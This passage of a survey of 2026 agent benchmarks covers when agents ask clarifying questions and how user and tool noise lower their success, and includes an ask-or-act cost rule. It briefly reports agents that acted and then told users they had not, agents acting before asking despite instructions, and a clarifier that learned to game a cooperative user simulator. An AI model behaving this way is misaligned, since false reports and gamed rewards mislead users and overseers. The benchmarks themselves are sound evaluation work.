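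The column for asking is approximate. A program looked for typical phrases anywhere in the conversation, so a question about something else could count. It also gave each reply only one label, so a reply that both declined and asked counted as a refusal. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 scored so much lower than the older GPT-5, but the labelling is unlikely to explain the gap between 97.5% and 8.5%.

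Specialised training seems to be part of the reason some models don't ask the user. Xlam-2 and Hammer are families of models trained specifically to call tools, and most models of this kind rarely asked. Size mattered much less. Among the general-purpose Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter version asked in 78.5% of conversations and the 32-billion-parameter version in 84.0%.

### Pairs of clear and incomplete requests

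A model that asks often may also ask when nothing is missing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentAbstain* to detect this. It has 263 pairs of tasks, each with a clear version that the agent should carry out and a faulty version on which it should either ask a question or refuse. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always asks or always acts scores 0%.

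For pairs in which the faulty version lacks a required value, the results for 17 models ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%:

| Model | Both versions correct | Held back correctly, if it got the clear version right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 36.9% |

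Each of these scores is based on fewer than 40 pairs, and each model attempted each pair once, so the margin of error is about 16 points either way. The top four could easily rank differently in a repeat. A safer conclusion is that good models from the first half of 2026 still wrongly acted on about a quarter to a third of the incomplete requests whose complete versions they could handle.

The benchmark also covers seven other faults, such as contradictory instructions and broken tools. Across all eight, agents held back and said so in 59.9% of the faulty tasks. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't make clear that anything was wrong. They went ahead in 19.7%, and in 2.6% they acted and then told the user that they had not.

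Agents were no more careful when a mistake would have consequences. They asked or refused in 63.0% of the faulty tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and in 62.0% of those that only needed information.

### Asking about the right thing

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who have different personalities and leave some of their requirements unsaid. It includes the newest models with measured rates of asking, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model in the benchmark asked in more than 5%.

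These rates are far below the 85% or more that several older models reached on BFCL, but the missing information is of a different kind. A tool schema lists the required arguments, so a model can see that the user hasn't given an access token, but the schema doesn't show that the user would rather avoid early flights. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes a similar point about questions in general. An ambiguous request contains its competing meanings, but a request with missing information gives no sign of the gap, and a model can fill it with an assumption and answer confidently.

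Many of the questions that agents did ask were not useful. Of the 609 questions from all the models in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, though some of these were harmless requests for confirmation. The other 23% were unrelated to any requirement. When users wanted to review an action before the agent took it, agents asked in 78% of cases, compared with 16% when users told them to go ahead.

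Agents that asked about an omitted requirement often still failed to meet it. On the information tasks, they asked about one 33 times and met it in only 10 of those cases. On tasks that involved taking an action, they met it in 14 of 20 cases. Part of the reason may be that the simulated users limited what a question could reveal.

How often an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to ask, found that methods that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in how well they recognised which requests needed a question.

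## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

A clarifying question is worth asking when the expected harm from acting on the agent's best guess outweighs the delay and interruption of asking. The expected harm depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm a mistaken action would do. With the same degree of doubt, an agent might need to ask before a bank transfer but not before a search.

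### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, acting on a wrong guess does harm *L*, and a question takes up the user's time and patience, a burden of *c* in the same units. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when *p* × *L*, the average harm from acting without asking, is greater than *c*.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident and the penalty for asking a question is 2. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio between the penalties matters.

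| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Better choice | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible transfer | 100 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Ask | 98% |
| Search | 10 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | Act | 80% |

The last column is 1 − *c*/*L*, the confidence at which asking and acting have the same expected loss. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold of 90% for acting would ask too often before searches and too rarely before transfers.

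*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that also covers questions that resolve only part of the uncertainty. It defines the value of a question as the agent's expected performance after getting the answer minus its expected performance now. A question has no value if no answer could change what the agent does.

One agent lists the user's possible intentions and gives each a probability. It then considers a few multiple-choice or yes/no questions, predicts the answers, and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts without asking if no question is worth that burden.

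One test combined two guessing games. Naming an animal from a list of 100 earned 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10. Each question deducted 0.05 points. In one example, an agent that weighed these stakes named the right animal after eight questions, at 55% confidence, while a rule of asking until 90% confident would have required 17. In the diagnosis game, an agent following the 90% rule would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer, but the agent that weighed the stakes continued to 13 and changed its diagnosis.

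Across all the tasks, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when each question carried a 0.20-point penalty, it scored −0.96, worse than asking nothing. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

### Cheaper options than a question

An agent often has options besides asking and guessing. The table below compares them for two cases, using invented numbers to show how the calculation works. In the transfer, the account number has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the car-loan quote described earlier, the agent assumes that there is no down payment. Suppose that assumption is wrong 30% of the time and a misleading quote does 10 units of harm.

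| Option | Assumptions | Transfer | Loan quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without comment | None | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask an open question | Costs 2 and settles the matter | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Look it up first | Costs 0.2 and reveals 80% of wrong account numbers, which the agent then asks about | 1.3 | No record to check |
| Confirm the value | Costs 1, and the user notices 90% of errors | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Act and state the assumption | Reading it costs 0.1, and users correct 80% of errors at a cost of 1 each | Too late | 0.9 |
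| Act and offer to undo | The bank holds the payment for an hour, and users cancel 70% of wrong ones at a cost of 5 each | 1.7 | Nothing to undo |

The lookup is the least burdensome option for the transfer. The agent might compare the name on the receiving account with the name the user gave. If they match, the chance of an error falls from 5% to about 1%, and the expected loss falls from 5 to about 1. That loss is smaller than the burden of a question, so the agent can go ahead. The lookup wouldn't catch a mistake in the amount.

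Stating the assumption takes the least effort for the loan quote, but it would be useless for an irreversible transfer. Telling the user "I assumed you meant the account ending 4821" after the money has gone can't reverse a mistake.

### Scoring a question by what it reveals

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, the clarifier, to decide when an agent should ask. The method works as follows:

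1. The agent makes a tool call and gets a result. The clarifier reads the conversation and writes either "NO" or one question.
2. During training, the clarifier writes eight alternative replies to the same situation, and a simulated user answers any questions.
3. The researchers know the user's true goal. They measure how probable the clarifier finds the text of that goal, with and without the question and answer.
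4. The score is the rise in the average log-probability per token. A reply of "NO" scores 0.
5. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely.

In symbols, if the goal *G* has *n* tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer, the score is:

(log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)) / *n*

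In one example, a customer wants to exchange black size 6 sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10 and use a gift card. Before any question, the average log-probability of the goal was −3.265. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange lowered it to −3.319, for a score of −0.054. Asking for the payment method raised it to −2.615, for a score of 0.650, because the answer included the gift card's number. That answer made each token of the goal about 1.9 times as likely on average (e^0.65).

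The clarifier can't calculate this score when in use because nobody knows the true goal. It relies instead on what it learned in training and never produces an explicit estimate of its uncertainty.

The score also leaves out the harm from a wrong call and the burden a question puts on the user. A gift card number is long and hard to predict, so learning it earns a high score. A one-word answer that decides between an exchange and a cancellation could earn less, though it may matter more. The request for confirmation earned a negative score, but confirming a value can be right before an irreversible action.

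Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with vague opening requests.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained clarifier (1.7 billion parameters) | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

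The trained clarifier asked less than half as many questions as the larger untrained model, and the agents did better with it. The gain was 3.7 points with the two sets of tasks weighted equally, but about 2.6 points, or roughly four more successes per agent, when averaged over all 165 tasks. Differences this small could partly be due to chance.

Missing information also caused few of the failures. With the weakest Qwen agent, the success rate was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the trained clarifier. When the user gave every detail at the start, the rate was only 18.0%. The clarifier therefore recovered nearly all of the loss caused by missing details, but the agent still failed most tasks for other reasons.

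The clarifier runs only after a tool call, so its question can come too late. One airline customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", and it was unclear whether that limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The agent made the upgrade before the clarifier asked which was meant.

### Making the question come before the tool

*GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the user's goal before the agent can see any tool that acts on it. The method builds on a system that describes each tool by its preconditions (what must be true before the agent uses it) and its effects (what will be true afterward), then shows the agent only the tool it needs next.

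GIST-CMTF describes a clarifying question in the same way, with an ambiguous goal as the precondition and a specified goal as the effect. If a hotel guest types "Please sort out booking HX4821", the method might give a 50% probability to changing the booking, 30% to canceling it and 20% to looking it up. It decides whether to ask by applying a threshold and a margin, like the earlier rule for choosing between similar names. The agent sees `change_booking` or `cancel_booking` only after the guest answers.

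Babu and Shukla compared GIST-CMTF with two simpler methods on 120 synthetic tasks, using seven models. One method always pursued the most probable goal, and the other chose the goal whose description best matched the request. Neither checked whether the goal was clear, though both could ask about missing values. The table shows how often agents carried out the wrong goal, and how often they asked a question under GIST-CMTF.

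| Request | Most probable goal | Best-matching goal | GIST-CMTF | Asked under GIST-CMTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (40 tasks) | 8.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Several possible goals (40) | 46.8% | 50.0% | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| Missing value (30) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 81.0% |
| Question required (10) | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| All | 19.4% | 16.7% | 2.5% | 66.0% |

Overall, agents completed 97.0% of tasks with GIST-CMTF, compared with 80.1% when they pursued the most probable goal and 82.9% when they pursued the best-matching one. They completed 99.5% when given the true goal.

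Agents asked questions in 66.0% of runs with GIST-CMTF, compared with 33.1% when they always pursued the most probable goal. The extra questions prevented wrong goals in about 17% of runs, or one for every two extra questions. Under the ask-or-act rule, they were therefore worth asking if pursuing a wrong goal is more than about twice as bad as asking a question.

That result depends on the mix of requests. On clear requests, choosing the best-matching goal never led to a wrong goal, while GIST-CMTF led to one in 5.0% of runs. If the test's error rates held elsewhere and all requests were either clear or ambiguous, GIST-CMTF would lead to more wrong goals than choosing the best match whenever fewer than about 9% of requests were ambiguous. A third of the test requests were ambiguous, which may be far more than a typical service receives.

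Fixed thresholds also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. Babu and Shukla describe a stricter version for actions such as sending, deleting and sharing, but don't report separate results for it. Their tools only simulated real actions, and asking a question always supplied the missing information.

### What can break the rule

The rule relies on the agent's confidence being accurate. If an agent reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, it will estimate the expected loss of a transfer at 1 and go ahead, when the true figure is 5. Dong and colleagues found that models' confidence was reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes do more harm.

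Asking also doesn't always correct the error. If it corrects only a share *s* of errors, the agent should ask when *s* × *p* × *L* > *c*. In Ray and Barres's tests of voice agents, even reading a value back and asking for the spelling corrected only 35% of errors. At that rate, a question about the transfer would save 0.35 × 5 = 1.75, less than its cost of 2, so under this rule the agent shouldn't ask. But the transfer would be no safer, so the agent should look for a better check or pass the request to a person.

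*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncooperative users affect a model's performance on ordinary ambiguous questions, without tools. A model earned 1 point for identifying what the user meant, minus penalties for message length and unhelpful exchanges. When simulated users contradicted themselves instead of cooperating, Qwen 3.5 Flash's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.40. Its rate of identifying the right meaning fell only from 71% to 67%, but the average conversation grew from 1.1 to 2.3 turns. Most of the drop in score came from these longer conversations, which real users might abandon.

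Users also tire of questions, so a tenth question is probably more of a burden than the first. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to each and acknowledge that this is a simplification. People may also start approving requests without reading them. If users notice only 40% of errors instead of 90% when asked to confirm a transfer, the total penalty for confirming rises from 1.5 to 4.0, not much better than acting without comment.

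Simulated users can make poor questions look useful. In early training runs, Deng and colleagues used a cooperative simulator that revealed more of the simulated user's goal whenever the clarifier asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The clarifier learned to repeat such questions. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulator that replied "No, that's all" to vague questions. They used the cooperative simulator again for the final tests, so the gains might be smaller with real users.

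### How to score needless questions and harmful guesses

If a test checks only the final result, an agent can pass by guessing, so *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) also checks whether the agent obtained the information it needed. In the benchmark's easier office tasks with faulty instructions, 22.7% of successful results came from agents that had not obtained it.

Xu and colleagues also compare the number of facts the agent requests with the smallest number needed to determine the right result. They count facts instead of messages, so one long question that requests ten facts counts as ten. In failed attempts, all nine models requested fewer facts than necessary, on average.

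Counting harmful guesses requires a record of what the agent changed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, 45 of which were ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two with that subject. Agents changed or sent something before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, despite instructions to ask. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

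*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores the questions an agent asks on coding and database tasks. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap in the instructions, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, mainly because GPT-5.4 resolved far fewer gaps.

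Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, so the score can't show whether an agent asks questions when nothing is missing. The score also gives a question about a trivial detail the same weight as one that prevents serious damage. *LHAW* (2026) flags several kinds of excessive questioning: repeated questions, questions about information already in the request, and sets of three or more questions that do little to improve the result.

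*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses existing BFCL conversations to test whether agents act on incomplete requests and whether they hold back on complete ones. It pairs 223 incomplete requests with their complete versions and counts the agent as acting if it tries to change something, but not if it only looks something up. The score averages how often the agent acts on complete requests and how often it holds back on incomplete ones, so always acting and always asking both score 50%. Qwen3.8-Max held back on 149 of the incomplete requests and looked something up first in 132 of those.

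GPT-5.4 did best, at 80.7%, but ranked sixth of seven models on BFCL's official score for the same incomplete requests. When Liu and Han added a line telling the model not to ask clarifying questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in how well it decided when to act. A developer who tuned a model to raise the official score could make it ask less without improving its judgement.

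A benchmark could account for the stakes by scoring agents with the penalties from the ask-or-act rule. In this example, each request has either one plausible meaning or two equally likely ones. An agent that guesses between two meanings receives half the full penalty whether or not the guess is right, so luck doesn't affect the score.

| Request | Number in the test | Cost of acting | Cost of asking |
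|---|---|---|---|
| Search, one meaning | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Search, two meanings | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Transfer, one recipient | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Transfer, two possible recipients | 2 | 50 | 2 |

Over these 100 requests, an agent that always acts loses 140 points and one that always asks loses 200. An agent that asks before every transfer but never before a search loses 104, and one that asks only when a request has two meanings loses 20. If four of the transfers were ambiguous instead of two, the agent that always acts would lose 240 points and become the worst of the four. Benchmarks should therefore publish results for each row, so that a bank and a search company can apply their own penalties and mix of requests.

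The test should deduct points for a question about a clear transfer, but not mark it as a failure. The tester knows that the account number is right, but an agent that is only 95% sure has good reason to confirm it. The test should also include some mistyped account numbers that look valid. Otherwise confirmation would never catch an error, and the agents that skip it would get the best scores.

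## How does user noise affect longer tasks?

User noise means faults in what the user types or how they behave during a conversation. On longer tasks, it lowered success rates by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points in the test with the most models. Some losses exceeded 25 points in tests that search for user behaviour an agent handles badly. Most of this noise is vague, contradictory or badly timed information, and very little is misspelling.

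### What changes over many turns

A hotel guest with two bookings in August might type "Please move my August booking to the 19th, add a cot and arrange an airport pickup". If the agent looks up the bookings and asks which one the guest means, that one question resolves the ambiguity. If it picks the wrong booking, it also adds the cot and the pickup to the wrong stay, and none of the calls returns an error. The agent might still notice while arranging the pickup that the guest's flight lands on another day, and undo the change.

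A longer task therefore gives an agent more ways to recover from a misreading, but also more tool calls that the misreading can spoil. Even if errors don't carry over from one step to the next, small failure rates add up. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations with a deliberately incomplete opening request and two follow-ups that depend on earlier turns. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed only 39.8% of full conversations. If success on each of the three requests were independent, it would complete about 34% of conversations (0.696³), so accumulated failures are enough to explain the gap. Every model scored lower on the follow-ups than on the first request, which could mean that early mistakes carried over or just that the follow-ups were harder.

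### How AgentNoiseBench generates its noise

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate user noise from tool noise (faults in what the tools return). They searched large logs of people's conversations with agents for problems that were common and took a lot of resources to handle, then sorted them into five types of user noise and five of tool noise. The table applies the user types to an airline passenger who asks exactly how many suitcases their reservation allows.

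| Type of user noise | What changes in the passenger's message |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | It no longer says "exactly" or mentions the reservation |
| Contradictory | The passenger thinks the limit is "either one or three suitcases" |
| Redundant | It asks the same question twice |
| Topic drift | It also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| Boundary probing | It asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable |

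None of the five is a misspelling, and the researchers leave typos to future work. The examples are also mild. The "contradictory" passenger is only unsure, and the agent can find the answer by checking the reservation once.

The tool noise is harsher than the user noise. In the matching examples, the reservation system fails to respond, leaves fields out, adds useless ones, includes a misleading note about free upgrades, or reports three bags in first class when the passenger has one in economy.

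A language model writes the noise, following a prompt that the researchers tuned to be as damaging as possible. They repeatedly adjusted the prompt, θ, to maximise

*L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), provided that *G*(*x*; θ) is still solvable

where *x* is a user message or tool result, *G* is the model that rewrites it, *A* is a reference agent and *L* is that agent's loss of performance. The reference agent was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They then froze the prompt and used it for every model they tested, including o3 itself, so that all the agents faced the same noise conditions. They don't explain how they checked that a task was still solvable. That matters most for false tool results: if the system reports three bags and no other source has the right number, even a perfect agent will give the wrong answer.

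The benchmark also counts a run as successful only if the final outcome is right and no step deviates because of the noise. This rule is meant to exclude lucky results, but it also fails an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it. The rule is harder to meet on longer tasks. An agent whose steps are each valid 98% of the time, independently, would pass only 67% of 20-step tasks (0.98²⁰). The paper describes its main scores only as average success over four runs, so it is unclear whether this rule applies to them.

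### The scores with and without noise

Wang and colleagues report testing 24 models, several of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 25 rows of results. They added noise to a quarter of the tasks from τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark described earlier, and from VitaBench, which covers everyday services such as food delivery and travel. They also tested question answering from documents, but only with tool noise, because those tasks have no conversation with a user.

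| Model | τ²-Bench: clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench: clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% | 53% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87% | 78% | 56% | 47% | 40% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 65% | 57% | 51% | 41% | 41% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% | 41% | 33% | 31% |
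| *Average of all 25 rows* | *63.6%* | *56.5%* | *41.8%* | *41.4%* | *33.5%* | *31.8%* |

User noise lowered the average score by 7.2 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 points on VitaBench. Every model scored lower on τ²-Bench, and all but one did on VitaBench, where Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking stayed at 31%.

User noise lowered o3's τ²-Bench score by only 2 points, one of the two smallest losses in the test. This is surprising because the researchers tuned the noise to harm o3's performance. Perhaps they could do little damage through the user's messages while keeping the tasks solvable. The sample is also small. The published airline scores for user noise are all multiples of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks run four times each, too few to reliably show small differences between models.

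### Do contradictions do the most harm?

Wang and colleagues' more detailed results don't support their conclusion that contradictory instructions are the most destructive kind of user noise and that ambiguity does only limited damage. They base that conclusion on an average over all their scenarios. The next table averages the change in score, in percentage points, over the 17 models listed for each of three scenarios.

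| Scenario | Ambiguous | Contradictory | Redundant | Topic drift | Boundary probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −18.2 | −14.2 | −8.3 | −10.0 | −6.1 |
| In-store services | −15.8 | −17.7 | −10.3 | −6.2 | −4.4 |
| Food delivery | −2.9 | +1.5 | +3.8 | +4.6 | +6.1 |

Ambiguity was the most harmful kind of noise in retail and delivery, while contradictions were the most harmful only for in-store services. In delivery, four of the five kinds of noise appear to have helped.

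The delivery gains probably come from a faulty baseline. The paper reports clean delivery scores beside both the user-noise and the tool-noise results, and the two sets disagree. GPT-5.2 scores 51.0% in one set and 62.1% in the other, and the 15 models that appear in both average 37.7% in one and 47.4% in the other. All five kinds of noise would lower the average if they were compared with the higher baseline.

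The table omits the airline results because they have a worse problem. Their scores for ambiguous users match those for misleading tool results to within 0.1 points in all 16 rows. Two separate experiments would not produce that, so someone almost certainly copied one set of numbers over the other. The boundary-probing scores are also identical to the clean scores in every row.

Ambiguity and contradiction both tend to do more harm than padding or digressions, and either of the first two could plausibly be the worst.

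### Is tool noise worse than user noise?

Wang and colleagues also say that agents are far more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. On τ²-Bench, tool noise was worse in all 25 rows, with an average loss of 21.8 points compared with 7.2 for user noise. The VitaBench results are weak evidence for a general rule, because tool noise was worse in 14 rows, equal in six and milder in five, and the average losses were 9.6 points for tool noise and 7.9 for user noise.

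Other tests point in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues ran 15,456 altered tests in ToolRobustBench and found that performance dropped especially sharply when they altered what the tools returned. In AgentRobustBench, altered tool results lowered scores by 29.3 points and altered wording lowered them by 2.7, though those tests consist of single requests.

Wang and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. A model has read so much ordinary language that it can often work out what a muddled sentence means, but it can't deduce the contents of a database. When a tool returns nothing, or something false, the agent loses its only evidence about the state of the world. Wang and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty at each step in 50 runs using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. Uncertainty was highest at the first step with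 user noise, whereas with tool noise it was high from the middle of the task to the end.

But this comparison is valid only if the user noise and tool noise were equally strong, which the design doesn't ensure. The researchers increased both as far as they could while keeping the tasks solvable, but that limit differs between the two. A user's message can become only so confusing before it no longer expresses the same request, whereas a tool call can fail completely and the task is still solvable if a later call works.

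The effects also vary widely within each category. In retail, complete tool failures lowered scores by 40.2 points on average and truncated results by 33.1, but superfluous data from a tool lowered them by only 7.1, much less than an ambiguous customer did. In delivery, complete failures lowered scores by 27.4 points, and the other four kinds of tool noise lowered them by between 1.6 and 6.5. A benchmark with fewer complete failures and more ambiguous users could easily reverse the ranking.

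A fairer test would make the two faults equally hard to repair. For example, a tester could delete the arrival date from the guest's message in one version and from the result of the first lookup in another. A perfect agent would then need exactly one extra step in both versions, asking the guest in the first and repeating the lookup in the second. Any difference in success would show which fault agents handle worse.

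Developers also need to know how often each fault occurs. On τ²-Bench, tool noise reduced performance about three times as much per affected conversation as user noise, so user noise would do more harm overall if it occurred more than about three times as often. On VitaBench, the threshold is only about 1.2 times. Wang and colleagues used their logs to choose common types of noise, but don't publish the frequencies.

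They did vary when the noise arrived. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the beginning or end. They suggest this is because agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left to get wrong late in a task. An early misreading may therefore be less dangerous than the hotel example implies, if the agent is still gathering information when it happens. A guest who gives a new date after the agent has started making changes could be the harder case.

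### Altering one source of information at a time

An agent on a long task works from written procedures, earlier conversation and tool descriptions as well as the user's instructions, and any of these can be faulty. In AgentPerturb (October 2026), Xu and colleagues altered one of these four sources at a time, in three ways. Their examples come mostly from a programming task.

| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
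|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Omits how long to keep stored data | Adds an earlier, unrelated request | Contains a typo or a self-correction |
| Procedures | Omit a required approval | Include an obsolete review process | Say to merge the code before testing it |
| Earlier conversation | Lacks the error report | Includes talk about another project | Links a setting to the wrong module |
| Tool descriptions | Hide a required argument | List duplicate tools | Call a tool `search-code` when its name is `search_code` |

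The "incorrect" user messages are milder than the label suggests. The model that made the changes was told to introduce only slips such as recognisable typos, homophones, altered capital letters and natural self-corrections, and to keep the meaning of names, numbers and dates. A second model rejected any change that would make a different answer correct. This part of AgentPerturb therefore mostly tests wording errors in long tasks, although the paper illustrates it with a wrong value, a request that names the wrong branch of a software project. The "incorrect" messages were not the most damaging change on either benchmark.

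Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that span several software applications, each graded pass or fail. Ten models attempted each task once in its original form and once with each of the 12 changes, for 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark.

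| | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean score | 70.3 | 25.0 |
| Average altered score | 55.0 | 18.4 |
| Loss in points | 15.3 | 6.6 |
| Relative loss | 21.8% | 26.4% |
| Smallest relative loss | 2.5% (Kimi-K3) | 11.6% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Largest relative loss | 46.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 55.6% (GLM-5.2) |

All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks when instructions were noisy. The more capable models tended to lose less, though the link was weak. The Toolathlon figures need some caution because they cover only the 25 of 79 tasks for which every version finished within the researchers' computing budget, which isn't a random selection. The average score with clean instructions was also only 25%, so a typical model solved about six of these tasks and had few successes that noise could turn into failures.

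On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more harm than any of the other 11 changes. On APEX-Agents, the harm was spread more evenly, with faulty procedures doing slightly more than the rest. These rankings come from the five models with detailed scores on both benchmarks. The benchmarks may differ because the professional tasks in APEX-Agents come with documents, where an agent can often find facts missing from the request.

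When a missing detail made a task impossible to finish, the agent was supposed to ask for it, and a user simulator would then supply it. The loss on Toolathlon therefore partly measures how often agents failed to ask. Stopping to ask questions would normally add turns, but changes to the user's message didn't lengthen the typical run. The median number of turns was 18% lower than in the clean version, although with 28 such comparisons this could be due to chance.

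### What 30 failures looked like

Xu and colleagues read the full record of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the original. In 27, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem, concluded that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user. In all 30 runs, it never raised the possibility that its instructions or other information had been altered.

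The most common first error, in 13 of the 30 runs, was accepting a wrong value and carrying it into later steps. The agent abandoned one run, and the other 16 went wrong through reversed judgements, invented identifiers, faulty code or forgotten requirements.

In one financial task, for example, the agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying a smaller one. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a business that earned $466 million. The gain is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price. It dismissed as irrelevant an instruction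 to hold the buyer's multiple constant, which was a clear sign that the calculation needed that number.

In this case, the agent could have recovered by reading the deck more carefully or by asking. The single missing number caused no problems until the agent settled on a formula that didn't need it.

The audit covers one model and all four sources of information, so it doesn't show how agents respond to faulty user messages in particular. It also includes only ten runs from APEX-Agents, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost an average of 41 points over 300 altered runs of that benchmark, the equivalent of 123 complete failures. Since the model attempted each version once, some of the 30 audited runs might have failed on a second attempt at the original task too. The researchers read only failures, so they can't say whether agents that voiced doubts were more likely to succeed.

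Noise can also make successful runs use more tokens. One model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens on average in successful runs on altered tasks than in successful clean runs. The median barely changed because the increase came from a few runs in which the agent kept repeating steps without making progress. A developer who looked only at typical conversations would miss it.

### Users who give details piecemeal

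The tests so far alter particular messages or documents. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, instead changed how the simulated user behaves throughout a conversation. Their method, TIPER, searches for a persona, a written description of a user's habits, that makes a given agent fail:

1. A simulated user with the current persona talks to the agent about ten or so practice tasks.
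2. A second model reads the conversations, looks for a weakness in the agent and rewrites the persona to exploit it.
3. Automatic checks reject personas that are unrealistic, tied to one task or too similar to earlier ones.
4. If the new persona lowers the agent's score, the researchers try it on a second set of tasks, and discard it if too many of the failures turn out to be the user's fault.
5. After 15 rounds, they choose the most damaging persona and test it on tasks that played no part in the search.

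The persona can change how users express themselves but not what they want. Users must answer direct questions accurately and may not invent facts or abandon an unsolved problem. They can be terse, mention one thing at a time or leave the agent's wrong assumption uncorrected.

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, success fell in all 12 settings tested, by 5.8 to 33.7 points, with a median drop of 16.1. The table shows six of these settings.

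| Setting | Default user | Evolved persona | Loss in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Food delivery | 66.7% | 41.7% | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |
| Coding | 44.6% | 27.2% | 17.4 | 7.0 to 28.6 |
| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Retail | 78.4% | 71.6% | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |

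The intervals for airline, retail and banking include zero, so those three losses could be due to chance. Agents also became less consistent. In telecom, the share of tasks GPT-5.4 solved in all three attempts fell from 70.4% to 35.2%. Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six other agents in four of the settings. Success fell in all 28 combinations of agent and setting, by a median of 22.9 points.

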